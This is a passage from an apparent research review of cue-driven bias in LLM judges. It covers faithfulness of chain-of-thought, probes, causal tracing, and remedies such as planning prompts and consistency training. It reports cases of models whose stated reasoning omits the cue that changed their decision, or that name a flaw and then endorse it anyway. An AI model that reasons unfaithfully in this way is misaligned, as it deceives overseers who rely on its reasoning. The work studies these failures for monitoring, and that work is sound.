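When the reasoning mentions the cue and the verdict changes to follow it, the judge may have given in. Balasubramanian and colleagues quote a model comparing the distances of a desk and a pillow. It decided that the hinted answer was spatially impossible, then chose it because it believed its instructions were to follow the hint. They call such reversals inconsistent reasoning, and found them more often when the cue opposed the correct answer. But a judge that cites a real chemist on a point it can't check has also mentioned a cue and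 followed it, and may have reasoned well. The acknowledgment rate rightly treats both cases as equally transparent, but it doesn't distinguish good judgment from bad.

Researchers usually call reasoning unfaithful when a cue changes the verdict but the reasoning omits it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) give an example from loan applications in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application associated them with a minority religion. When the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. In one pair of applications that were identical apart from religion, it called the applicant's debt an insurmountable problem in one and said that good credit outweighed the same debt in the other.

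This looks like steering, because the model interpreted the same fact differently. But religion could also have determined the decision directly, and the model could then have produced the argument about debt to justify it. The text alone doesn't show which happened. Some decisions may also have changed by chance, since they changed in both directions and only the imbalance is evidence of bias.

Studies also classify the same text differently. Arcuschin and colleagues count a statement that religion is "not a factor" as a mention, even if the decision changes. Balasubramanian and colleagues would call the same reasoning unfaithful, because the model mentioned the cue but claimed to discard it.

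### When reasoning omits the cue but still carries information

A chain of thought could be useful even if it doesn't list every influence on the model's answer. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it only has to correlate with the behaviour being monitored. Zaman and Srivastava offer two kinds of evidence for a similar view. They think many explanations that omit an influence are incomplete rather than misleading.

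One study generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the probability that at least one would acknowledge the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached about 90% with 16 chains from Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. Additional chains made little difference when the hints were tags or black squares. If each chain were equally likely to acknowledge the hint, a 13% chance per chain would be enough to reach about 90% across 16 chains. An auditor who read only one chain would then usually find no acknowledgment, though reading several would help.

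Their second, stronger kind of evidence comes from a version of the transplant test that separates the hint's direct effect from its indirect effect through the reasoning. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains contained no acknowledgment of the professor. Neither effect was consistently larger. The direct effect was significantly larger for Gemma on two sets of questions, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two.

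This is evidence for steering alongside a direct effect. Part of the professor's influence came through the argument, so reasoning that omits the hint can still affect the answer. Two weaknesses may have inflated the indirect effect. If the chains came from cases where the answer had switched, they would favour the hinted option even where the switch was due to chance, a problem that also affects the experiment by Macar and colleagues. The method for detecting mentions of the hint was also poor. It found only 31% of them, and only 36% of those it reported were real. Combined with its 80% overall agreement with human labels, these figures imply that about one in eight of the chains it classed as not mentioning the hint in the checked sample did mention it.

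There can also be signs in the reasoning of a bias that the model never states. *BiasTrace* labels six behaviours in chains of thought about social stereotypes and relates them to biased answers. Openly attributing a trait to a group without justification did not predict biased answers overall, but it did when the question lacked the information needed to answer it. Bringing in outside knowledge about demographic groups also predicted biased answers, and overthinking was the strongest predictor. The length-controlled analysis described earlier establishes a link only for overthinking.

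Combinations of behaviours were more strongly associated with biased answers than single behaviours were. When a model overthought and also made group assumptions or used outside demographic knowledge, up to 30% of its answers were biased, compared with 0.72% overall. Models' own warnings about stereotypes did not reliably prevent bias. With an ordinary prompt, models that gave themselves such warnings while also overthinking and using outside demographic knowledge produced biased answers at up to 34 times the baseline rate. This combination did not stand out when the prompt warned against bias.

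The researchers then wrote these patterns into instructions for a language model that rated other models' reasoning. They tested it on reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, a model they had not used to find the patterns. The ratings correlated with biased answers at 0.08 to 0.41, compared with 0.01 to 0.19 under standard instructions. These correlations may be partly trivial, because a chain of thought often reveals the answer before the model gives it. The result also concerns stereotypes rather than planted surface cues.

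Gema and colleagues asked two language models to detect when another model had adopted a user's preference, with and without access to its chain of thought. Access helped the weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, whether the preference came from the user's message or from a tool. It detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna only when the preference was in the user's message, where models were more likely to state their decision to follow it.

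## What happens inside the model

A judge's written reasoning can omit a cue that changed its verdict, so some researchers examine the model's internal states instead. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, has 2,560 activations per token at each layer. A cue can affect the verdict only through these activations, so they are a natural place to look for its influence.

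### Probes and causal tracing

A linear probe is a simple formula for estimating one fact from a model's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a common way to build one, using questions that a model answers with "yes" or "no". The experimenter averages the activations that precede each answer, then subtracts the "no" average from the "yes" average. Suppose each token had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 1) before a "no". The difference is (2, 0), a direction in which only the first number changes. The probe scores a new example by how closely its activations point in that direction, so (3, 1) gets a higher score than (1, 1).

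Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random example from one group higher than a random example from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A successful probe shows that the model represents a piece of information, but as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that the model uses it. In the oil and water example, the activations will almost certainly encode the fact that answer B contains a reference, because the model has to read the text before judging it. A probe could therefore detect the reference equally well in a judge that ignored it. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, since the information may be present in a form that the probe can't read.

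A probe can also pick up something other than what its builder intended. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same activations of Qwen3.5-4B as it reasoned about puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. The other identified the model's final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance.

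A probe could read the final answer mainly when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 86% one token before. A probe that reads "A" halfway through a judge's reasoning may therefore show only that the judge is about to write the letter A. But when Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with thinking on, a probe could read its final answer more easily than the next option it would mention. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe between the two experiments, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

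Causal tracing tests whether a model uses part of its input. The experimenter runs a prompt normally and saves the activations, then runs it again with random noise added to some of the tokens, which disrupts the answer. Putting the saved activations back at one layer shows how much of the original answer returns. If restoring the activations at the tokens of the invented reference brings back a verdict for B, the verdict depended on something those tokens carried. The method doesn't reveal which property of the reference mattered.

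### Four sources and one impossible statistic

*Trust, but Don't Verify* combines both methods with a large behavioural experiment. Pradhan and Goley showed models a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party gave conflicting estimates of a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. The model then gave its own estimate.

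The scenarios varied in how the analyst presented the estimate. In the retention scenario, the analyst either only claimed that 75% of customers stayed, also described the method (18 months of data on 2,400 accounts), or added a confidence interval as well. The valid interval ran from 72% to 78% and the impossible one from 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, sampling error alone produces an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%, so the impossible one is more than 50 times too narrow. In the advertising scenario, the impossible figure was a p-value lower than the study design could produce. In the disease scenario, it was a correlation of 0.97 between measurements too noisy to correlate so strongly.

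A sound method is a good reason to trust the analyst, but an impossible statistic is not. It can only help the analyst's case by making the message look rigorous, so it serves as the surface cue here. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as follows:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the analyst says 75% and the others average 46%, the analyst's influence is 0 when the model answers 46% and 0.5 when it answers 60.5%.

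When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics, which should have added no influence, added about 74% as much as valid ones did. For example, if describing the method gave the analyst an influence of 0.30 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.45.

The models could identify some of these flaws when given only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review. Under that prompt they also criticised every valid message, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. They then measured how often the models questioned the same statistics in their reasoning about the four sources, and how often the models endorsed the analyst anyway. The table gives the range across five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1. It excludes the sixth model, GPT-5.4, because its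 reasoning isn't visible.

| Scenario | Named the flaw in isolation | Questioned the statistic among four sources | Endorsed the analyst after questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 12–29% | 48–77% |
| Advertising | 0–15% | 1–5% | 84–96% |
| Disease prevalence | 75–97% | 1–6% | 32–96% |

In one case, Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious and unrealistically precise, then decided to give the analysis significant weight. Acknowledgment rates would not reveal this problem, because the model described the flaw but made little use of it.

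Endorsing a source after questioning one of its figures isn't always a mistake, since a typing error in an interval doesn't invalidate 18 months of data. The doubts may also have made endorsement less frequent. In a check of 100 reasoning passages from all conditions, the automatic classifier found an endorsement of the analyst in 92, so the endorsement rates of 48% to 77% after questioning in the retention scenario are probably lower than usual.

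The scenarios also differ widely, which the overall figure of 74% does not show. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over all patterns of agreement. An equal share would be 25%. Each cell gives this share with a sound method and no statistics, then with valid statistics, then with impossible ones.

| Model | Customer retention | Disease prevalence |
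|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60%, 72%, 60% | 74%, 75%, 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44%, 66%, 44% | 76%, 84%, 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35%, 48%, 43% | 51%, 62%, 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45%, 62%, 46% | 61%, 69%, 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33%, 44%, 40% | 55%, 63%, 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35%, 65%, 51% | 74%, 90%, 95% |

In the retention scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit. When Pradhan and Goley asked Opus which source was most credible, it chose the analyst 94% of the time if the message had no statistics and 52% if it had the impossible interval. The stronger models evidently give less credit to statistics when the flaw is visible from the numbers alone.

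In the disease scenario, every model gave the impossible correlation more credit than the valid one. This is the clearest failure in the experiment, since five of the six models could usually identify the flaw in isolation. A correlation of 0.97 looks like better evidence than 0.71 unless one checks whether the measurements allow it. The advertising results are less informative because the models rarely recognised the flaw in that scenario, even when looking for one.

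### The same pattern with reasoning on and off

Four of the models are hybrids, so Pradhan and Goley could compare the same weights with thinking on and off. The prompt asked for the estimate before the explanation, so with thinking off the models wrote no reasoning before their estimate.

In both modes, impossible statistics gave the analyst nearly the same influence as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley put the difference at no more than 0.03 for each of the four models, though another of their tables gives 0.08 for Sonnet. These averages combine all three scenarios, so they could hide an improvement. If reasoning reduced the analyst's influence when the interval was impossible but increased it when the correlation was impossible, the two changes would cancel out.

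Thinking changed how much a sound method added to an analyst's influence on the models. Compared with a bare claim, a method with valid statistics raised that influence by 0.11 for Qwen with thinking off and by 0.24 with thinking on. The increase grew from 0.48 to 0.53 for Sonnet and from 0.48 to 0.50 for Opus, but shrank from 0.35 to 0.33 for Haiku. Qwen's change came from giving less weight to bare claims, which is a sensible result of thinking harder. None of the models checked the numbers more reliably with thinking on.

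OLMo changed in a similar way during training. Between its first stage of fine-tuning and its last stage of reinforcement learning, the difference in influence between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards correct answers to problems whose premises are nearly always true, so checking the premises does little to increase the reward.

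### A signal that fades during reasoning

Pradhan and Goley built probes for the two open-weight models, Qwen and OLMo. One probe separated messages that used a suitable method from messages that used impressive but inappropriate techniques. The other separated valid from impossible statistics. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another to find out whether the models represent these differences in a general way.

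| Probe | Qwen, before and after reasoning | OLMo, before and after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable or unsuitable method | 0.83, 0.64 | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Valid or impossible statistics | 0.52, near chance | 0.56, near chance |

The AUC of the method probe fell by about 0.2 in both models after reasoning. However, Qwen's estimates depended more on how the analyst presented the claim when the model reasoned. This is evidence against interpreting the fall in AUC as displacement, in which the model relies less on the style of the message by the end of its reasoning.

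The signal can fade without losing its influence because the probe reads only the token right after the reasoning. The analyst's message is still in the prompt, and the model can use it again when it writes the estimate. The model may also have stated its assessment in the reasoning. Once it has written that the analyst's method is the most rigorous, it can use that text without encoding the information in the form the probe was trained to detect.

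Displacement of a surface cue would require the impossible statistics to lose their influence on the estimate. Even a complete loss of the signal that separates suitable methods from unsuitable ones wouldn't count, because a model should make that distinction and its judgments would be worse without it.

The probe for valid statistics never found a general signal among four sources, before or after reasoning. When the models saw only the analyst's message, the two groups were much easier to separate, averaging 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the presence of other sources suppresses the signal. However, those averages count a probe as successful even if it gets nearly every case backwards, as happened in several pairings with the disease scenario. The models therefore had no single signal for "impossible" even when the message appeared alone. Among four sources,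 a probe trained and tested within the retention scenario still separated the two intervals almost perfectly in OLMo, with an AUC of 0.995. The probe may have been detecting the unusual digits, but the activations still differed between the two intervals.

The label on the method probe also needs some caution because messages with unsuitable methods were shorter. Removing the effect of length lowered the probe's AUC in OLMo from 0.92 to 0.79, which left most of the signal intact.

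Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, adding noise to the analyst's description of the method and statistics and then restoring the activations layer by layer. In Qwen, this text mattered most in the lower layers, and the position where the model writes its estimate became more important at around layers 46 to 52 of 64. The layer-by-layer effects were almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, restoring the text made hardly any difference.

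This is better evidence than the probes that the model uses the analyst's wording. But two messages can have the same effect at the same layers without the model confusing them, so the curves alone don't show that the model overlooked the error. The researchers also made the model write its estimate immediately, without reasoning first, so, as they acknowledge, the results can't establish that the same pathway determines the estimate after a long chain of thought.

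### A checklist that also reduced trust in valid evidence

Pradhan and Goley then tried to make the models apply their existing knowledge. A general instruction to think critically had little effect. An instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced trust in impossible and valid statistics by similar amounts in most models. Opus was the exception, as its trust fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones.

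The third instruction was a checklist. The models had to check whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits and whether the method suited the design, and then give less weight to sources that failed. An ordinary user couldn't write such a list without knowing in advance what was wrong. The table shows the analyst's influence with and without the checklist, calculated from the published changes.

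| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.28 | 0.68, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.19 | 0.72, 0.42 | 0.08, 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.54 | 0.10, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.01, 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.48 | 0.00, 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.81 | 0.06, 0.11 |

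The checklist lowered trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones in Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, and the drop was large for Sonnet. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, because every model that lowered its trust in impossible statistics by more than a trivial amount also lowered its trust in valid ones. That standard is strict, since the gap between trust in valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, which means the checklist did help them tell good statistics from bad. Some of the lost trust may be reasonable, because the valid correlation of 0.71 is close to the limit for such measurements, which the researchers put at between 0.62 and 0.75.

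### A physician's wrong answer

A more familiar cue, an expert's opinion, may act on the representation of the correct answer. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave medical exam questions to three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. After the options, they added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a wrong answer was right.

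The models followed the hint more often as the person's rank rose. On questions they had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma, while the first-year student's had little effect. Deferring to a physician may be reasonable, since the models got only about 60% of all questions right on their own and a physician might well do better.

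Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the hint takes effect. This method converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. In Gemma, the correct letter led at first, regardless of who gave the hint. The physician's choice overtook it at layer 28 and stayed ahead. This happened at layer 17 in Llama and layer 29 in Qwen.

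They also trained probes to identify the correct option from Gemma's activations on prompts without a hint, then applied them to prompts with one. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On questions where the hint had not changed the answer, the probes remained almost perfect. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the correct answer.

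The measurements don't establish that the hint erased the correct answer. The probes were trained on questions without the hint, where the correct letter was also the letter the model was about to write. They could therefore have learned to read the model's next letter, the same confusion that Han and colleagues found. If so, their accuracy had to collapse on questions where the model was about to write the physician's letter instead. Joswin and colleagues' non-linear probe also failed, but it had the same problem because it was trained on the same data. A probe trained on activations with the hint would be a better test, because it could learn to find the correct answer even if the hint had changed how the model stores it.

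A causal experiment gives firmer evidence that the physician's influence passes through these layers. For each question, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the activations without the hint from those with it, then added the difference to a run without the hint. This changed between 63% and 82% of the answers to the physician's choice. Adding the difference recreates the hinted run's activations at that layer and position, so the result shows that those activations are enough to determine most of the answers.

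Adding the average difference across all questions changed at most 7% of the answers, about as many as a random change did. Joswin and colleagues infer that there is no general "trust the expert" signal. But the physician endorsed different letters on different questions, so averaging would largely cancel out any push towards a particular letter. In a more convincing second test, Joswin and colleagues added the average difference between the physician's hint and the student's hint to runs that already contained a hint from someone of lower rank. This also had almost no effect.

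When Joswin and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models didn't reliably return to the correct answer. Their examples suggest several reasons. In one, Gemma diagnosed a diabetic patient correctly and listed the right laboratory values, exactly as it had without the hint, then chose the physician's option, which contradicted those values. The hint seems to have affected the verdict directly, bypassing the reasoning. This example is also hard to reconcile with erasure, because the model could still write out the facts it needed.

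Qwen's reasoning changed instead, in a way that resembles steering. Without the hint, it recognised the caramel-like smell of a baby's nappies as a sign of maple syrup urine disease. With the hint, it attributed the smell to a different disorder, for which the physician's answer would be correct. In another case that resembles steering, Llama used the word "prevalence" to identify a study design correctly, but left the word out of its reasoning when the physician preferred another design.

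These are selected examples, and Joswin and colleagues don't report how often reasoning restored the correct answer. The probes and causal tests used models that answered with a single letter, so they can't show what happened to the correct answer while a model was reasoning.

### First guesses that reasoning can override

Reasoning can overturn a first answer when the model can work out the right one. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, how often a letter appears in a word. To get its first guess, they closed its thinking section before it could reason and took the most common of 64 answers. This guess was right for 55.8% of the words, compared with 99.2% after reasoning.

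The test words were deliberately difficult, with the target letter appearing at least three times and some identical letters side by side. Models read several letters as one token, so they can't easily count letters directly, but they can spell out the word and then count. The task is therefore a good example of a clear item on which a quick answer fails. However, it contains no planted cue, and a wrong guess about a word may be easier to correct than an expert's opinion that remains in the prompt.

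DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned longer when its first guess was further from its eventual answer. Dang and colleagues tested whether the guess causes the extra length with two interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model.

In one experiment, the question was removed from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer in its reasoning, and the model continued from its own text. This shortened the rest of the output by 31% to 54%, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the counting tasks and rose by 2 to 10 points on harder ones.

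Removing the question leaves the model with less to check its answer against, so shorter reasoning doesn't prove that the first guess was responsible. The difference between items is more informative. With the question present, reasoning on the Chinese counting task was 31.5% longer for words where the first guess was far from the final answer than for words where it was close. Removing the question reduced this gap to 15.2%. On a set of competition maths problems, the gap fell from 43.1% to 12.5%. The question therefore seems to bring back the first guess whenever the model returns to the question. Dang and colleagues also found that the model's attention to the question was more than four times as high when it was about to reconsider as during the rest of its reasoning.

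The second intervention changed the guesses themselves by training the model on letter counts, such as how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". The training data contained 50 rephrased statements about each of 500 words. Some versions of the model learned false counts for words it had guessed well, and others learned true counts for words it had guessed badly. The controls learned statements about unrelated words.

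| Training | Reasoning length, control and trained | Accuracy after reasoning, control and trained |
|---|---|---|
| False counts | 356, 455 tokens | 89.5%, 83.4% |
| True counts | 601, 412 tokens | 67.0%, 76.6% |

The change in accuracy bears more directly on displacement than the change in length, which Dang and colleagues emphasise. False counts lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.53, and true counts raised them by 0.48. The planted belief therefore still influenced the answer after the model had reasoned. The training may have affected the counting as well as the first guess, so these figures are only a rough equivalent of a cue weight.

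The model's first guess usually loses its influence quickly in this task. Dang and colleagues took 100 words for which the model first guessed 2 but correctly answered 3 in the end, and asked for an answer after each sentence of reasoning. On average, the model had abandoned its guess after one sentence, typically having spelled out the word by then. When the initial bias was stronger, the change was gradual. The researchers selected only cases that ended correctly, so the results show how fast reasoning can override a guess but not how often it does. This measure tracks the answer the model would actually give, unlike the fading probe in Pradhan and Goley's study.

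A probe could still identify the first guess with 72% accuracy at points where the model was about to reconsider. The model therefore appears to retain some trace of the guess after abandoning it, or at least some feature of the question that predicts the guess.

### Is this conflict detection?

The extra reasoning resembles the conflict detection that hybrid accounts describe in people, but in those accounts the conflict comes before deliberation and prompts it. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, the model wrote about the same amount before its first reasoned answer whether or not that answer contradicted its guess, and the extra text came afterwards. So the conflict was between the guess and the result of reasoning, and it led the model to check an answer it already had.

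Much of that checking was also unnecessary, since cutting it short hardly reduced accuracy. The model had often replaced a wrong guess before the extra checking began.

Pradhan and Goley's results are a further reason for caution. A model that detects a conflict between a stated sample size and an impossible interval should examine the interval more closely. Even in the retention scenario, the models questioned the interval in at most 29% of their reasoning passages. They may not have detected a conflict, or they may have detected one without writing about it.

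### Closed models

Probes and causal tracing require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini. Pradhan and Goley could therefore study only the behaviour of their three Claude models and GPT-5.4. They found that impossible statistics influenced these models too, but they can't show that the influence follows the same path as in Qwen. In the retention scenario, the impossible interval had a share of the influence in Qwen but none in Opus, which suggests that the path may differ.

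Experimenters can remove a question halfway through a chain of thought only if they can see and edit the text. If a closed model hides its reasoning, outsiders can vary the prompt and sometimes switch thinking on or off. This shows whether a cue still affects the verdict, but not how. The companies that build these models could run the same probes and interventions.

The open models in these experiments have also been fairly small, and those whose activations were read or changed had 4 to 32 billion parameters. None of the experiments examined a judge's activations while it compared two answers, one of which contained a planted cue. A direct test would add an invented citation to one answer, trace its effect on the judge's activations with reasoning on and off, and check at each stage whether removing that effect changes the verdict.

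## Telling the model how to reason about the cue

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably stop a surface cue from influencing a model's judgment, so some researchers have tried to change the focus of the reasoning through instructions, training or a second model. If these methods work where longer reasoning fails, the content of a chain of thought matters more than its length.

### Selective correction and general distrust

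A remedy can make a judge harder to mislead without making it better at weighing evidence. A judge that ignores every reference won't be misled by the invented book in the oil and water example, but it also won't benefit from a real handbook that lists the two densities. Selective correction reduces a judge's reliance on misleading cues but not on sound evidence, while general distrust reduces its reliance on both. Pradhan and Goley's checklist produced some of each in the strongest models.

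The next table shows four imaginary judges with a content weight of 1. A reference changes the log-odds of choosing an answer by 1 if the judge counts it in the answer's favor, by 0 if the judge ignores it, and by −1 if the judge counts it against the answer.

| Judge | Accuracy with an invented reference on the worse answer | Accuracy with a real reference on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy, trusts every reference | 50% | 88% |
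| Selective correction | 73% | 88% |
| Ignores every reference | 73% | 73% |
| Opposes every reference | 88% | 50% |

An experiment with only misleading references would rank the last judge highest and couldn't distinguish the second from the third. Testing for selective correction requires measuring both columns with and without the remedy. The remedy should raise the first number without lowering the second.

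Length, majority opinion and authority all need this full test, whereas a judge should simply ignore position.

### Planning before judging

After finding that reasoning models did worse on BiasBench, Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy called PlanJudge. The judge first receives or writes an evaluation plan that separates the main criteria from secondary ones, then follows it step by step to compare the two answers. For the oil and water question, a plan might be to establish which liquid is denser, check each answer against that, and treat presentation as secondary.

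Huang and colleagues wrote some plans by hand for each type of problem, had the model write others, and combined the two approaches in a third version. The prompt for a model-written plan contains the user's question but not the answers, so padding or a citation in an answer can't influence the criteria. Withholding the answers at this stage should help reasoning judges if they go wrong on BiasBench because attractive features of an answer influence their choice of criteria.

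| Model | No plan | Hand-written plan | Self-written plan | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25% | 92.11% | 81.25% | 98.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00% | 75.00% | 81.25% | 97.50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50% | 87.50% | 75.00% | 93.59% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.50% | 82.50% | 83.75% | 95.00% |

With the combined plan, R1 made 2 errors on the 80 items instead of 28, and V3 made 1 instead of 15. V3 is not a reasoning model, so the gain doesn't depend on training for long chains of thought. V3 with a plan also made far fewer errors than R1 reasoning freely. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that what a judge attends to matters more than how long it reasons.

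However, the prompt for the second step also tells the judge not to let the length or order of the answers influence it. Huang and colleagues mostly used each benchmark's default prompt for the comparison without a plan, so some of the gain may come from this warning rather than the plan.

The hand-written plans may also reveal the answer. Huang and colleagues print theirs only for RewardBench, where the plan for the Chat category says that the inferior response "is typically brief". A judge would not normally know this difference between the benchmark's paired responses. If the plans for BiasBench described its worse answers similarly, they would have told the judge which misleading cue to expect.

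Self-written plans are a fairer test, and they helped only the two reasoning models. R1 and QwQ-32B each got 13 more items right, V3 got the same number as before, and Qwen2.5-32B got 6 fewer. The gains raised R1 to V3's unaided score and QwQ-32B to just above Qwen2.5-32B's. Planning therefore seems to have corrected a weakness of the reasoning models, as we would expect if their criteria had shifted to fit the answers. This test may still contain hints, because the planning prompt has a slot for the item's category, and BiasBench names its categories after the biases.

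With only 80 items, the exact scores are uncertain, but a reduction from 28 errors to 2 is too large to be due to chance. A bigger problem is that a judge could also score well by rejecting long answers, since only the worse answers in BiasBench have the attractive features.

Results on other benchmarks count somewhat against that explanation. The combined plans raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points on LLMBar and by 0.4 to 3.4 points on RewardBench. A judge that penalized length would do badly in RewardBench's Chat category, where the better answer is typically longer, yet R1 lost less than a point there and V3 gained almost 4. But the plan for that category included an instruction to prefer detailed answers. A better test would use the same plan both for pairs where the longer answer is padded and for pairs where it adds relevant facts.

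### Warnings, self-reflection and worked examples

Wang and colleagues tried three simpler remedies on the judges they had tested for bias. First, they warned judges about each cue, telling them to form their own opinion before looking at what others think, check experts' claims, give every position equal attention and ignore irrelevant details. Second, they prompted self-reflection by telling judges to examine their reasoning for bias and correct it, without naming any cue. Third, they gave judges five worked examples for each bias, each with an analysis of why the facts should prevail over the cue.

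They tested these remedies on the factual accuracy pairs (a preference set called Truthy-DPO) and the chemistry questions. The table gives average accuracy across the five judges. The no-cue column comes from the original tests, which used no remedy.

| Cue and test set | No cue | Cue, no remedy | Cue and warning | Cue and self-reflection | Cue and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preference pairs | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
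| Majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Authority, preference pairs | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Authority, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

Wang and colleagues report changes relative to the second column, such as the 27-point gain from worked examples in the first row. They treat these changes as reductions in bias, but removing a cue's influence can't by itself raise accuracy above its level without the cue. On the preference pairs, the authority cue had lowered the judges' accuracy by one point on average, and worked examples then raised it by 14. In chemistry, the majority note had not lowered average accuracy, and self-reflection raised it by 8 points. Most of these gains must therefore have another source.

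The examples may have raised accuracy by teaching the judges to oppose the cue. In the printed examples for authority and majority opinion, the professor and the majority both support a wrong option. The test items follow the same pattern, so a judge that rejected whatever the cue supported would choose correctly in every preference pair. On a chemistry question with ten options, rejecting one helps much less. This fits the results for majority opinion, where the examples raised accuracy by 27 points on the preference pairs but by only 4 on the chemistry questions.

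The examples may also have changed how the models approached the questions. Llama 3.3 answered 35% of the chemistry questions correctly without the majority note, but 81% with both the note and the examples. Ignoring the note can't explain that increase. Each example includes a written analysis, so the model may have started to write one before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 43% to 30% in the same test.

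The last row of the table is the best evidence that the remedies work. The professor's endorsement lowered chemistry accuracy by 16 points on average, and each remedy recovered at least three quarters of the loss without raising accuracy above its original level. But the professor always endorsed a wrong option, so the remedies may have made the judges ignore professors altogether.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that self-reflection works particularly well for reasoning models, while worked examples help ordinary models more on preferences. The averages give little support to the claim about self-reflection.

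| Gain from self-reflection | Two reasoning models | Three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, preference pairs | 12 points | 8 points |
| Majority, chemistry | 8 points | 8 points |
| Authority, preference pairs | 0 points | 1 point |
| Authority, chemistry | 16 points | 16 points |

Percentage points may understate the benefit to R1. Its accuracy in chemistry with the majority note rose from 81% to 92%, which in log-odds is nearly twice V3's gain from 47% to 60%. On the preference pairs, worked examples also helped the reasoning models and the others by similar amounts. The reasoning models gained 24 points against the majority and 12 against authority, while the others gained 28 and 14.

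None of the remedies did much to reduce the effect of position. On the preference pairs, judges were 4 points more accurate on average when the better answer came second. The gap was 6 points with the warning, 9 with self-reflection and 4 with worked examples. Opposite changes in individual models can cancel out in these averages, but the averages give no evidence that judges disregard the order when told to.

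### Training on reasoning written without the cue

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train away this kind of bias. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo a multiple-choice question without a cue and saved its chain of thought. They then added a cue to the question and trained the model to respond with the saved reasoning. The method needs no answer key, because the model only has to reason as it would without the cue.

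The training cue was a user's suggestion that a particular answer might be correct. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to oppose suggestions, as Wang and colleagues' judges may have learned to do from worked examples. Because the suggestions were random, the model should learn to ignore them.

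They tested the trained model on new tasks with the cue used in training and eight others, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model chose that answer because of the cue. For the order of two answers, it shows how often swapping them changed the verdict. The control model had the same amount of extra training, but on prompts without cues.

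| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
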